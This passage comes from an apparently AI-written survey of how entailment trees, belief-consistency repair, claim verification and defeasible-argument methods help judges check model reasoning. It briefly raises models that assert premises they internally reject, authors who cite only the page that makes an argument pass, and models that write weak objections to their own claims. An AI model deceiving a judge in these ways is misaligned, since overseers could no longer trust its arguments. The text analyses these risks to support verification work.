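It is unsurprising that consistency rose, because the solver is designed to avoid broken rules. Accuracy is a better test of whether the repairs brought the beliefs closer to the truth, and it changed by at most one point. The negation rules contributed more to consistency than the entailment steps did. On a separate set of EntailmentBank questions, removing the negation rules lowered consistency from 96.1 to 90.4 percent, while removing the entailment steps lowered it to 93.8 percent.

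BeliefBank raised accuracy much more than REFLEX did, partly because its answer key favoured it. Its rules also came from outside the model, so they could supply knowledge that the model lacked. REFLEX uses only the model's own beliefs, so if the model holds the false ones more strongly, a repair makes its beliefs less accurate. In one case the model accepted two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater. It had correctly rejected the conclusion that river deltas could always provide freshwater, but the solver changed that label to "true".

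Kassner and colleagues call REFLEX's explanations faithful because the program takes its answer from the repaired graph. They make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. The repair doesn't change the model, which would still answer "no" if asked directly whether heating ice leaves a puddle. The repaired graph therefore contains a sentence that the model does not believe, if believing a sentence means answering "yes" when asked whether it is true.

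### Explaining both possible answers

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method with GPT-3, without further training. To test the statement "war cannot have a tie", the program prompts GPT-3 to explain why it is true and, separately, why it is false. It may then prompt for reasons for and against each explanation.

The program also tests whether GPT-3 accepts either a sentence or its negation, but not both. GPT-3 failed when it accepted both "one is a number that comes before zero" and "one is a number that comes after zero". The program keeps only the branches that end in a sentence that passes, and a MaxSAT solver then chooses the most consistent set of labels.

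Jung and colleagues compared their method with asking GPT-3 for the answer directly, using three datasets of true-or-false statements that test common sense or factual knowledge. Accuracy rose from 58.1 to 72.5 percent on Com2Sense, from 54.1 to 69.5 percent on CSQA 2.0 and from 60.3 to 85.2 percent on CREAK. Part of the gain came from a separate NLI model that judged how the explanations were related. When they used GPT-3's own probabilities instead, accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6 percent.

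Unlike entailment trees, these trees also cannot combine two premises in one step, because each explanation supports or opposes a statement by itself. True explanations are not a reliable sign of a right answer either. Experts read the accepted explanations for 50 questions the program answered wrongly, and for 42 percent of these questions every explanation was factual.

### A model's beliefs about a whole topic

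All these programs except BeliefBank collect beliefs for one question at a time. Weir and colleagues instead tried to write down a model's core knowledge of a topic, which they call a *microtheory*. GPT-4 wrote 20,561 sentences that would entail the answers to 854 school science questions. Removing paraphrases and sentences that others already implied left 8,722. Another program then chose up to 1,000 of these that were useful for proving many different answers.

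A search program that took its premises only from Wikipedia could build a complete tree for 84 percent of the correct answers to new questions. Adding all of GPT-4's sentences raised this to 92 percent and raised the accuracy of the program's own answers from 69.2 to 78 percent. With 1,000 selected sentences, accuracy was about 73 percent.

A short list like this could save a judge a lot of work, because someone could check the 1,000 sentences once and reuse them in many trees. Until someone checks them, the larger number of complete trees is weak evidence that the answers are right. When all of GPT-4's sentences were available, about three-quarters of the leaves came from them, so those trees mostly show that the answers agree with other things GPT-4 wrote.

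The method was less useful for medical exam questions, which depend more on isolated facts about particular diseases. Weir and colleagues estimate that building a collection with at least one key fact for 90 percent of new questions would take about 940 training questions in science and 8,953 in medicine.

### What a yes answer shows

A single "yes" is weak evidence of a stable belief. For example, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when the question began with one of its own earlier answers, that swallows are not fish.

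Later models are also sensitive to wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and the researchers kept only those that both it and a separate NLI model classified as having the same meaning as the original. They also removed randomness from the models' answers. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. But depending on the model and the questions, up to 47 percent of questions got different kinds of answers when reworded, such as a correct answer to one wording and a wrong answer, or none, to another.

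The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included several small open ones, so the leading models of late 2026 may answer more consistently. The models also had to answer in their own words, and yes-or-no answers may vary less. Still, a program like Entailer could guard against the problem by asking about each premise in several wordings, along with its negation, and keeping the premise only if the answers are consistent.

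A "yes" may also fail to reflect what the model represents internally. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) therefore used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a sentence as true, false or neither. They also measured how stable each belief was. A model may give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", its belief about Oslo is less stable.

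Dies and colleagues measured the stability of a belief *P* by pairing it with every other sentence *x* that the model did not regard as false. For each *x*, they used a probe on the statement "Given *x*, *P*" to estimate the probability of *P* if *x* were true. The stability of *P* is the share of these sentences for which that probability stays above the model's threshold for belief.

Across 12 models, the median average stability of a model's beliefs was 0.88 for city locations and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. In 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable ones with similar probabilities when a user repeatedly challenged them. Two leaves with the same score in an Entailer tree could therefore shift by different amounts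 when a user challenges them.

Probes learn from sentences that people have labelled, so a probe may detect some feature that usually accompanies true sentences rather than whether the model treats them as true. Even a perfect probe would only show what the model believes, and those beliefs can be false even when they are stable and fit well together.

These trees are most useful to someone who already knows the subject. Such a reader who sees "copper is magnetic" in a proof can tell where the answer went wrong and correct that belief. In a small trial with BeliefBank, a person corrected about six false beliefs early on, which raised consistency and F1 on the remaining beliefs by about two points. Asking the model to check the premise is little help to a reader who doesn't know whether copper is magnetic, because a model that wrongly believes a premise will confirm it. A deceptive model could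 also say "yes" to a premise it represents as false.

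## Finding leaf premises and checking that they are true (2018 to 2026)

Several programs take their leaf premises from a corpus (a collection of texts), because a reader who doesn't know whether copper is magnetic needs evidence from outside the model. The program has to find the right sentences, and then someone has to decide whether they are true.

### Premises that look nothing like the hypothesis

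Search programs usually look for texts that resemble the query, but a tree may need premises that don't resemble its hypothesis. One EntailmentBank hypothesis is that an astronaut requires the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack to breathe. Its tree uses the sentence "a human is a kind of animal", which shares only the word "a" with the hypothesis. That helps explain why Dalvi and colleagues' search, which used the question and answer as its query, found only 66.1 percent of the needed sentences.

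*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the leaves that a single search found with the ones it missed. Although the search compares sentences by meaning and doesn't require matching words, the leaves it found shared 28.5 percent more single words and 68.6 percent more two-word phrases with the hypothesis than the missed ones. The missed leaves were also deeper in the tree, averaging 3.0 steps from the root compared with 2.3 for the found ones.

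Their program, IRGR, uses what it has already found to search again. In the eruption tree, "ash blocks sunlight" shares no word with the hypothesis, "eruptions can cause plants to die". IRGR finds its first 15 sentences with the hypothesis alone, then adds the sentences it has found to the query. If "eruptions produce ash clouds" is among them, the new query can lead to "ash blocks sunlight". A version of T5 then writes one step, and IRGR searches again with the hypothesis and that step. IRGR repeats this cycle until a step reaches the hypothesis.

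On the full corpus, IRGR matched the reference tree for 11.5 percent of questions, compared with 2.9 percent for EntailmentWriter, a model about ten times larger. Without the new search after each step, IRGR matched 8.2 percent. This fell to 3.2 percent when the first search also used only the hypothesis, so more than half of the gain came from improving that first search. IRGR produced no perfect trees for questions whose reference tree had three or more steps. Even when Ribeiro and colleagues put the correct intermediate conclusions into the queries, the search found every leaf for only 51.5 percent of questions.

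### Breaking the hypothesis down until it matches a text

Working backward from the hypothesis is harder when every leaf has to come from a corpus, because few possible proofs use only sentences in the corpus. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022) estimate that Entailer, which can stop at any premise its model rates as true, considers at most a couple of dozen ways to break down a hypothesis. Their own program, NELLIE, has to consider hundreds or thousands.

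NELLIE first looks for a sentence in WorldTree that entails the hypothesis by itself. If there is none, it writes pairs of premises that might entail the hypothesis together. To keep these premises close to the corpus, it uses templates that match WorldTree's phrasing, such as "… is a kind of …", or takes one premise from the corpus and writes only the other. Classifiers discard pairs that don't seem to entail the hypothesis, and the program repeats the procedure for each premise it hasn't found in the corpus. Like Entailer, it picks the answer option with the highest-scoring proof.

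NELLIE answered 71.4 percent of EntailmentBank's questions correctly, while a version of Entailer of the same size scored 48.7 percent and a much larger version scored 73.2 percent. The test suits NELLIE because most of the premises in the reference trees come from WorldTree. NELLIE's most common failure was not finding a proof of the right answer.

It also found proofs of wrong answers in which every leaf was true. One concluded that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm an ecosystem. Another concluded that cutting wood with a saw requires light. Its premise "saw requires light" had been matched to the corpus sentence "seeing requires light", apparently because "saw" is also the past tense of "see".

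NELLIE needs a corpus of short, self-contained facts. TREEWISE, its successor, can use Wikipedia. Weir and colleagues describe a loop with seven stages, which the program runs for each sentence it tries to prove:

1. Retrieve about 30 passages and check whether any of them entails the sentence. If one does, the sentence is proved.
2. Check whether the sentence paraphrases one that the program has already considered, and if so, share the work on both.
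3. Write about 30 short inferences from the passages.
4. Propose about 40 sets of premises that might entail the sentence, with prompts that encourage the use of those inferences.
5. Merge sets that have the same meaning.
6. Discard sets that fail an entailment check.
7. Run the loop again on each premise in the remaining sets.

The inferences in the third stage are necessary because a 100-word Wikipedia passage can rarely serve as a premise unchanged. The search stops after expanding 80 sentences, or earlier if it has found a proof and no unfinished branch could score higher.

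Weir and colleagues compared TREEWISE with two simpler programs that each wrote five trees per answer and kept the best. All three used a step classifier trained on stricter labels. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Program | EntailmentBank with WorldTree | EntailmentBank with Wikipedia | HotpotQA with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREEWISE | 79.2 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| One step at a time, no search | 66.4 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
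| Whole tree at once | 68.7 | 57.6 | 48.5 |

Replacing WorldTree with Wikipedia lowered TREEWISE's score by 6 points and the simpler programs' scores by about 10. HotpotQA asks about obscure facts, such as which director's mob films a certain actor appeared in. On these questions, the step-by-step program with an ordinary classifier scored 49.4 percent, 2 points below TREEWISE. With 419 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

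### Checking a claim against evidence

*Claim verification* is the task of checking a statement against texts. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that set the pattern for later work. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering them, for instance by negating them or making them more specific. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that justified the choice.

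*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a typical fact-checking program, which retrieves documents, picks the relevant sentences from them, and decides whether those sentences support or refute the claim. The first such program gave the right label for 50.9 percent of claims, but it gave the right label and also found the right evidence for only 31.9 percent. Picking the sentences was the hardest step.

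According to *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese counterpart to FEVER, 87 percent of FEVER claims require evidence from only one Wikipedia page. Later datasets have harder evidence requirements. *FEVEROUS* (2021), for example, includes evidence from tables, and its baseline system scored only 0.18.

The boundary between "refuted" and "not enough info" depends on how much the annotator may assume. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence that she is a Colombian singer. The annotators' instructions were to choose "not enough info" because people can have two nationalities, although many readers would call the claim refuted.

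### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Language models give long answers, so researchers now split an answer into *atomic claims*, each containing one piece of information, and check them separately. The leaves of an entailment tree are already separate sentences, so researchers can use the same checkers on them.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well 13 models judge whether a document supports a statement, using examples from 14 datasets. They found that 6.7 percent of the examples had wrong labels and another 9.1 percent were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, the best score without worked examples in the prompt rose from 76 to 86 percent (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels). The 86 percent came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Like BaRDa, the cleaned set leaves out disputed cases, which raises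 the score.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, could tell if numbers in papers written by AI agents came from the sources given for them. The model recognized 95 percent of the correct attributions, and on a held-out part of the data 89 percent of the claims it accepted were correct. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 incorrect ones, or 36 percent. Most of the claims it accepted were correct because about three-quarters of all the claims were correct. If half of the claims had been wrong and the error rates had stayed the same, only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.36), or about 73 percent, of the accepted claims would have been correct. The 36 percent figure is therefore more important than the 89 percent figure for a reader checking an untrusted author.

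A separate program in the same study used fixed rules to compare claims with the sources. In the held-out data, 51 of the 52 claims that both the program and Opus 5.5 accepted were correct. Only about half of the correct claims were accepted by both, so a person would have to check the rest.

Weaker models often make the opposite mistake. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 answered "not enough evidence" for many scientific claims that the evidence supported or refuted. Combining each model with an NLI classifier and treating every disagreement as undecided made the results worse. For Qwen3, this fixed 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones. A judge has to spend extra time on a claim needlessly marked "not enough evidence", whereas a wrong "supported" verdict puts a false leaf in the tree.

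A claim's importance also matters when evaluating fact-checkers. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six models tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, so an average over all claims hides this difference. Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking the four or five leaves of an average EntailmentBank tree would cost over $30.

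### Claims without context and sources that disagree

A sentence can lose its meaning when a program takes it out of its document. Seo and colleagues discarded about 42 percent of their original examples because a language model judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself. One of these statements was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. Names cause the same problem. Wikipedia mentions many things called United, so "David Beckham was with United" is clear only to someone who knows about his career.

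According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the checking method SAFE rewrites vague references before looking for evidence, and the later method VeriScore uses the surrounding sentences when it extracts claims. But context can also distract a model. In Niwa and colleagues' tests, all four open models did worse when given the original question and answer along with the claim. An author can avoid much of this problem by writing leaves that each make sense alone.

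Two sources may disagree because one is out of date. Niwa and colleagues attached a date to every claim because the answers to 46 percent of the questions in their collection could change over time. A leaf such as "Alice is the CEO of Company X" also needs a date. Other conflicts remain after the dates are known. If one reliable page supports a claim and another contradicts it, none of FEVER's three labels would show the reader that the sources disagree.

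A source may also be wrong. FEVER's labels depend on what Wikipedia states, so a program that labels a false claim "supported" can be scored as correct if Wikipedia contains the same error. Niwa and colleagues accept evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and publicly traded companies. This excludes anonymous blogs, but a ministry can still publish a mistake. Agreement between several sources helps only if they didn't copy from one another.

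### A false conclusion from documented leaves

Even an accurate source can support a false leaf. In this invented example, a haulage company wants to know whether its lorry can use a bridge:

- The loaded lorry can safely cross the bridge at rush hour.
  - The loaded lorry weighs 18 tonnes.
    - The empty lorry weighs 10 tonnes. (Source: registration document)
    - Its load weighs 8 tonnes. (Source: delivery note)
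  - The bridge can safely carry any vehicle of up to 20 tonnes. (Source: inspection report, page 2)

Both steps are valid, and each leaf appears in its document. But page 9 of the inspection report adds that the limit assumes only one vehicle on the bridge at a time. At rush hour vehicles queue across the bridge, so the conclusion is false.

The mistake is in the leaf about the bridge, which is false without the condition on page 9. A verifier that receives only page 2 will label it "supported", and so would most people. TREEWISE could also miss the condition, because it divides Wikipedia into 100-word passages and checks them one by one. If the author restores the condition, the leaf becomes "the bridge can safely carry any vehicle of up to 20 tonnes that is alone on it". The step then needs another premise, that the lorry will be alone on the bridge, which no document supports.

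An author who wants the tree to pass has good reason to cite only page 2. Giving the verifier the whole report would help if it found the relevant content on page 9, but that is harder than checking one passage. Niwa and colleagues found that models scored lower when they had to find the relevant content in longer sources or in several of them. It might work better to ask separately for every condition or exception that the document attaches to the leaf.

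### Premises that no text states

Some premises are too obvious for anyone to write down, such as the fact that a suit of armour is made of metal. When Weir, Clark and Van Durme gave NELLIE a list of such facts, its accuracy on OBQA rose by 11 to 12 points. Other premises describe the situation in the question, such as "a ball rolls down a hill", so NELLIE treats the question's text as a source. These premises are a small problem for a weak judge, who usually knows facts like what armour is made of and can check the leaf without a document.

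Obscure facts are harder to check, because both the judge and the corpus may lack the information needed. In *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia written by language models, the fact-checking model is instructed never to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. A second paper with almost the same title, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), reports on 20,092 claims from such an encyclopedia. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94 to 56 percent, while the share it refuted stayed below 2 percent. The claims that nobody could check may include many false ones, so these figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

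More evidence would not settle a value judgment. Niwa and colleagues' annotators labeled 9.1 percent of the claims "unevaluable", a category for subjective opinions and other claims that are neither true nor false. An argument for building a new bridge might need the premise that shorter journeys are worth the loss of a meadow. A survey can show how many residents agree, but not whether they are right. The best an author can do is state the judgment as a separate leaf, so that readers who reject it can see which part of the argument they disagree with.

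Nobody can check a prediction until the date arrives, but an author can often replace it with a claim about the present. One question in Niwa and colleagues' collection was whether Japan would abolish a gift-tax exemption from 2024. The model's answer was that no such decision had been announced, which the annotators could confirm. The new leaf is easier to check but gives the conclusion less support, because the government could still announce the change later. Similarly, "traffic will double by 2040" can become "the council forecasts that traffic will double by 2040". The tree then needs another premise about how accurate the council's forecasts are, but a judge can at least look up its past forecasts.

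## Conclusions that new information can overturn (1980 to 2026)

The argument about the lorry failed because of one condition on page 9 of the inspection report. In strict logic, an extra fact can't overturn a step in this way, because deduction is *monotonic*. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. In symbols, if *P* ⊨ *c*, then *P* ∪ *Q* ⊨ *c* for any further premises *Q*. New information may show that a premise is false, but the step from the premises to the conclusion remains valid.

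In everyday inference, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, and knows that birds generally fly, will conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they will drop that conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds generally fly.

When a judge checks steps one at a time, nothing outside a deductive step can overturn a correct decision to accept it. A verdict on a defeasible step is provisional, because it depends on facts that the judge may never see.

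### Default logic and argumentation frameworks

Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) gave such inferences a formal rule, the *default*, written α : β / γ. It allows a reasoner who believes α to conclude γ, as long as β is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes. For Tweety, the default is

Tweety is a bird : Tweety flies / Tweety flies.

A reasoner that knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude that he flies, because nothing it knows conflicts with that. It can no longer draw this conclusion once it also believes that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. A default step cannot be checked by itself, because whether the middle part, β, is consistent depends on the whole set of beliefs.

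Defaults can also conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Reiter's logic allows two sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't, and neither takes priority.

Phan Minh Dung (1995) set aside what arguments say and considered only which arguments attack which. His *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with a list of attacks. The dispute about the lorry might contain three arguments:

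- A: The lorry can safely cross at rush hour, because it weighs 18 tonnes and the bridge can carry vehicles of up to 20 tonnes.
- B: That limit applies only to a vehicle alone on the bridge, and at rush hour vehicles queue across it.
- C: A warden will hold back the other traffic while the lorry crosses.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. One cautious way to settle such a dispute is *grounded semantics*:

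1. Accept every argument that has no attackers. Here that is C.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. C attacks B, so B is out.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all out. B was the only attacker of A, so A is in.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave any remaining arguments undecided.

The lorry may cross. Without C, B would have no attackers, and A would be out. A fourth argument, that the warden goes home before rush hour, would attack C and reverse the result again. If B and C attacked each other, the procedure would have no unattacked argument to start from, and all three arguments would stay undecided.

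A program can carry out these steps without understanding the arguments, but the result is only as reliable as the list of arguments. If nobody has read page 9, the list contains no attackers of A, and the procedure accepts A.

Later systems also represent the structure inside each argument. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) uses ASPIC+, a system with three kinds of attack. An opponent can *undermine* A by disputing a premise, for instance by showing that the load weighs 12 tonnes. They can *rebut* A by arguing for the opposite conclusion, perhaps with an engineer's calculation that the bridge would fail. Or they can *undercut* A by arguing that the inference does not apply here, as Toulmin's rebuttals did. B is closest to an undercut. A reader can undermine an entailment tree by rejecting a leaf, but the tree has no place for the other two kinds of attack.

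### Explanations, updates and conflicting rules

Researchers have built several datasets to test whether language models can make such inferences in English. Abductive NLI (Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) tests *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation. Each problem gives two observations and two possible explanations of what happened between them, and the model picks the more plausible one. For example, if Sam leaves the kitchen window open in the morning and finds flour all over the floor in the evening, "A cat got in" is a better explanation than "Sam bought a new fridge".

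The step about the Moon has the same form, since reflected sunlight is a possible explanation for why the Moon is bright. To judge such a step, a reader has to compare it with other explanations. Abductive NLI provides an alternative, but an entailment tree doesn't. Even the better of two explanations may be wrong.

Defeasible NLI (Rudinger and colleagues, 2020) gives a model a premise, a hypothesis that is plausible but not certain, and a third sentence. The model decides whether the third sentence strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. For example, if the premise is that a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, the hypothesis may be that she is listening to music. "She is tapping her foot" strengthens this hypothesis, and "the cable is hanging loose" weakens it. Deveci and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, gets 82.4 percent of these problems right, where guessing would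 score about half. Because the dataset supplies the third sentence, this score doesn't measure whether the model can think of such facts itself, as someone checking an argument must.

Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, tested conflicts between rules. A program generates facts about animals playing a board game, rules that may contradict each other, and a list of which rules take priority. The model has to decide whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. One problem, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

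- The frog has $81, the lion has $48 and the dog has $3.
- Rule 1: If the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields.
- Rule 2: Anything that attacks the cat's fields does not build a power plant near them.
- Rule 2 takes priority over Rule 1.

The frog has more than the other two combined, so Rule 1 applies. The solver still has to check Rule 2, which would override Rule 1 if it also applied. Nothing shows that the frog attacks the fields, so the frog builds the power plant. If Rule 1 had priority, the solver could have ignored Rule 2. The models did slightly better on datasets where most conflicts were of that easier kind. Many problems also leave out a fact that the model should know, such as Montreal being in Canada.

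Each version of the dataset has 1,000 test problems, divided equally among the three answers. Models trained on similar problems did reasonably well when the proof took one step and much worse when it took two or three. All the models did worse as the number of conflicts rose, and they often gave a wrong proof for a right answer. A tuned version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters correctly answered "unknown" to 268 of about 333 unprovable problems at depth 1, but to only 2 at depth 2. It labelled almost all the rest as provable or disprovable.

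Models have since improved a great deal. On a version of BoardgameQA with deeper problems, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 41.0 percent for GPT-4o, 53.0 for o3-mini and 75.5 for DeepSeek R1, where guessing would score 33.3. By September 2026, Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.8 percent on the original dataset, so resolving conflicts by explicit priorities is no longer much of an obstacle at its depths.

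### Models that notice a problem and keep the conclusion

BoardgameQA presents all the information at once, whereas *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reveals it one fact at a time. It uses invented words so that prior knowledge of real animals would not help the models. After each new fact, the model must determine whether the hypothesis holds and, in problems about defaults, whether the fact strengthened or weakened it.

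Most of the nine models accepted supporting facts far more readily than facts that defeated their conclusion. On problems about defaults, GPT-5.1 responded correctly to only 3.5 percent of the facts that should have made it give up a "yes". Some models identified such facts correctly but still usually gave the wrong verdict. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4 percent of them as weakening the hypothesis, but its verdict was right only 20.3 percent of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 percent.

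Extended thinking almost removed this bias in Qwen3-32B, cutting the gap between the model's accuracy on supporting and defeating facts from 67 percentage points to about 1. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points, so thinking does not reliably remove the bias. The study did not include the stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

A judge with this weakness could find a real objection to a step and accept the step anyway. One precaution is to have the model list objections and let a program work out which conclusions still hold. But the model may be unreliable even at listing objections. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before asking for the verdict, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labelled correctly fell from 97.0 to 26.4 percent.

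ArgGYM tests how well models work out the status of claims, mostly in symbols. Its 1,440 problems include deciding which claims survive under grounded semantics, explaining why a claim fails, and changing a set of rules so that a chosen claim stands or falls. The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 percent of the problems completely, but only 57.5 percent of those about why a claim fails. The test did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Many answers were nearly right. On the problems about which claims survive, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got every claim right in only 35.8 percent of them. Misjudging a single claim can reverse the verdict on an argument, so a program should work out the status of claims whenever the attacks between them are written down.

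Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, using a program to check its answers. Its success rate on new problems rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent on the six tasks that involve changing the rules or preferences to get a required result, but only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent on the six that involve analysing a given set of rules. This was one training run on one small model. If the pattern also holds for arguments in English, this kind of training would improve a model's ability to construct arguments much more than its ability to judge them.

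### Inferring a missing premise

A proof search can fail because a premise it needs is missing. Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, built a program that writes the missing premise. One model combines known sentences into new conclusions. Another works backward, taking a goal and one known sentence and writing a premise that would complete the step.

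Suppose someone removes "ash blocks sunlight" from the eruption example. Given the goal "eruptions block sunlight" and the premise "eruptions produce ash clouds", the second model should write something like "ash clouds block sunlight". The program then does a round-trip check by giving the new sentence and the known premise to the first model, and keeps the new sentence only if that model produces the goal.

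METGEN tries to derive its missing premises from the sentences supplied, but Sprague and colleagues' program can leave the new sentence as an assumption. The round trip tests whether that sentence completes the step, not whether it is true. For the step about the Moon, the program could write "anything bright at night reflects sunlight", which would pass the check even though it is false for stars.

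### What a hedge leaves out

An author can also avoid a defeasible step by weakening its conclusion. Dalvi and colleagues give this step from EntailmentBank, slightly reworded here, as an example of inference from a rule, a type that makes up about a third of the steps they sampled:

- Species that resemble each other may have a common ancestor.
- Rhinoceroses resemble horses.
- Therefore, rhinoceroses and horses might share a common ancestor.

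The underlying inference is an abduction, in which a shared ancestor explains the similarity, though the step looks deductive because it applies a stated rule to a case that fits. The inference is also defeasible, because distantly related lineages can evolve similar features independently, as sharks and dolphins did. All known life shares some ancestor, so the interesting claim is about a fairly recent one. The conclusion survives this objection because "may" and "might" make it so weak that hardly anything could refute it.

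The word "might" doesn't show how strong the evidence is. "Might share a common ancestor" is equally correct whether the similarity is in body shape or in thousands of genes. It would also remain correct if a later study made a recent shared ancestor very unlikely, so a judge who approves the step confirms very little. The next step up the tree may then treat "might share" as "share", and a judge who sees only that step can't tell how strong the evidence for the original "might" was.

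### Probabilities, objections and labels

One remedy is to replace the vague word with a number. A step might be labeled 0.9, meaning that the conclusion is 90 percent likely given the premises. This separates a strong inference from a bare possibility. However, people asked for such estimates in uncertain NLI agreed only moderately, and the numbers still have to be combined across the tree.

The probability assigned to a step also depends on what its premises leave out. The probability that Tweety flies might be 0.9 given that he is a bird, and 0 given that he is a penguin. An author who knows that Tweety is a penguin can omit that fact and still correctly label the step 0.9. The judge needs the probability given everything relevant that anyone knows, and no label on a single step can guarantee that.

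Another remedy is to write the objections into the argument, as Wigmore did in his charts. Freedman and colleagues (2025) used *argumentative language models*, which build an argumentation framework around a claim to verify it. According to Deveci and colleagues, the framework makes the verdict explainable and open to challenge. A reader who disagrees can dispute a particular argument, which a bare "true" or "false" doesn't allow. But the framework contains only the objections that somebody thought of. If the model arguing for the claim also writes the objections, it can write weak ones, so a different model or person should attack the argument.

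A third approach is to label each step with its kind of inference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCHE*, gave ten models the introductions of 70 articles from *Nature Communications*, along with points from the abstracts they cite. Each model had to lay out the reasoning behind the article's main idea as a tree. Every step had to have one of three patterns:

| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
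|---|---|---|
| Deduction | a general rule and a case that falls under it | what the rule implies for the case |
| Induction | particular cases and what they have in common | a general rule |
| Abduction | an observation and some background knowledge | a hypothesis that explains the observation |

A panel of three models judged whether each conclusion followed, given the label on the step. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, got 41.4 percent of its steps right, and the average was 28.3 percent. Much of the error came from failures to follow the format, because a step with mismatched premises counted as wrong without further review. Grok 3 got 33.1 percent of all its steps right, but between 74 and 87 percent of the correctly formatted ones, depending on the kind of inference. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned badly.

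The scoring panel agreed with human annotators more than 88 percent of the time, but the main text and the appendix name different panels, and both panels include models that were being tested. The tests also measured only whether models can produce labelled trees, not whether the labels help a reader find mistakes.

Labelling a step "induction" or "abduction" can prompt the right question, as Walton's critical questions do. A reader who sees "induction" can ask whether the cases are typical, and one who sees "abduction" can ask what else would explain the observation. But the abduction pattern has no place for a rival explanation, so whoever judges the step still has to think of one.

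### Adding the hidden assumption

A defender of ordinary entailment trees can reply that a defeasible argument needs no special treatment because it is a deductive argument with a missing premise. On this view, adding the premise makes the step valid, and any remaining doubt is about whether a leaf is true.

Any step from *P* to *C* becomes valid with the extra premise "if *P*, then *C*", and such a premise is easy to add. In one tree from ARCHE, a model started from the fact that capturing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive and takes a lot of energy. It then added its own rule that, if so, "alternative methods are needed". Someone who thinks the cost will soon fall can reject this rule, but the form of the step doesn't show that the rule is open to doubt.

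For Tweety, the added premise could be "all birds fly", which is false. "All birds fly except penguins" is also false, because of ostriches, and a longer list of exceptions would still have to cover injured birds and newly hatched chicks. The premise could instead be "all normal birds fly", but then the tree needs another leaf, "Tweety is a normal bird". To check that leaf, a judge has to rule out every exception, which is as open-ended as listing them. No document is likely to state that Tweety is normal, so a fact-checker that looks for supporting text would have to answer "not enough info".

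An added premise helps more when it is specific. "The lorry will be alone on the bridge" is useful because it names the condition the argument depends on, and someone can check it. "Nothing else affects whether the lorry can cross" makes the step just as valid but gives nobody anything definite to check. Adding premises also works well where the exceptions form a closed list, as in a board game and sometimes in a contract or a statute.

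Authors should state specific assumptions as leaves, but a judge should not count the resulting validity as evidence for the conclusion. When the possible exceptions can't all be listed, the assumption that there are none deserves only as much confidence as the search for them. A tree doesn't record that search, so the judge would need to know who looked for objections, what they had access to, and whether they had a reason to want the argument to fail.

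## Checking single steps: from entailment classifiers to language-model judges (2018 to 2026)

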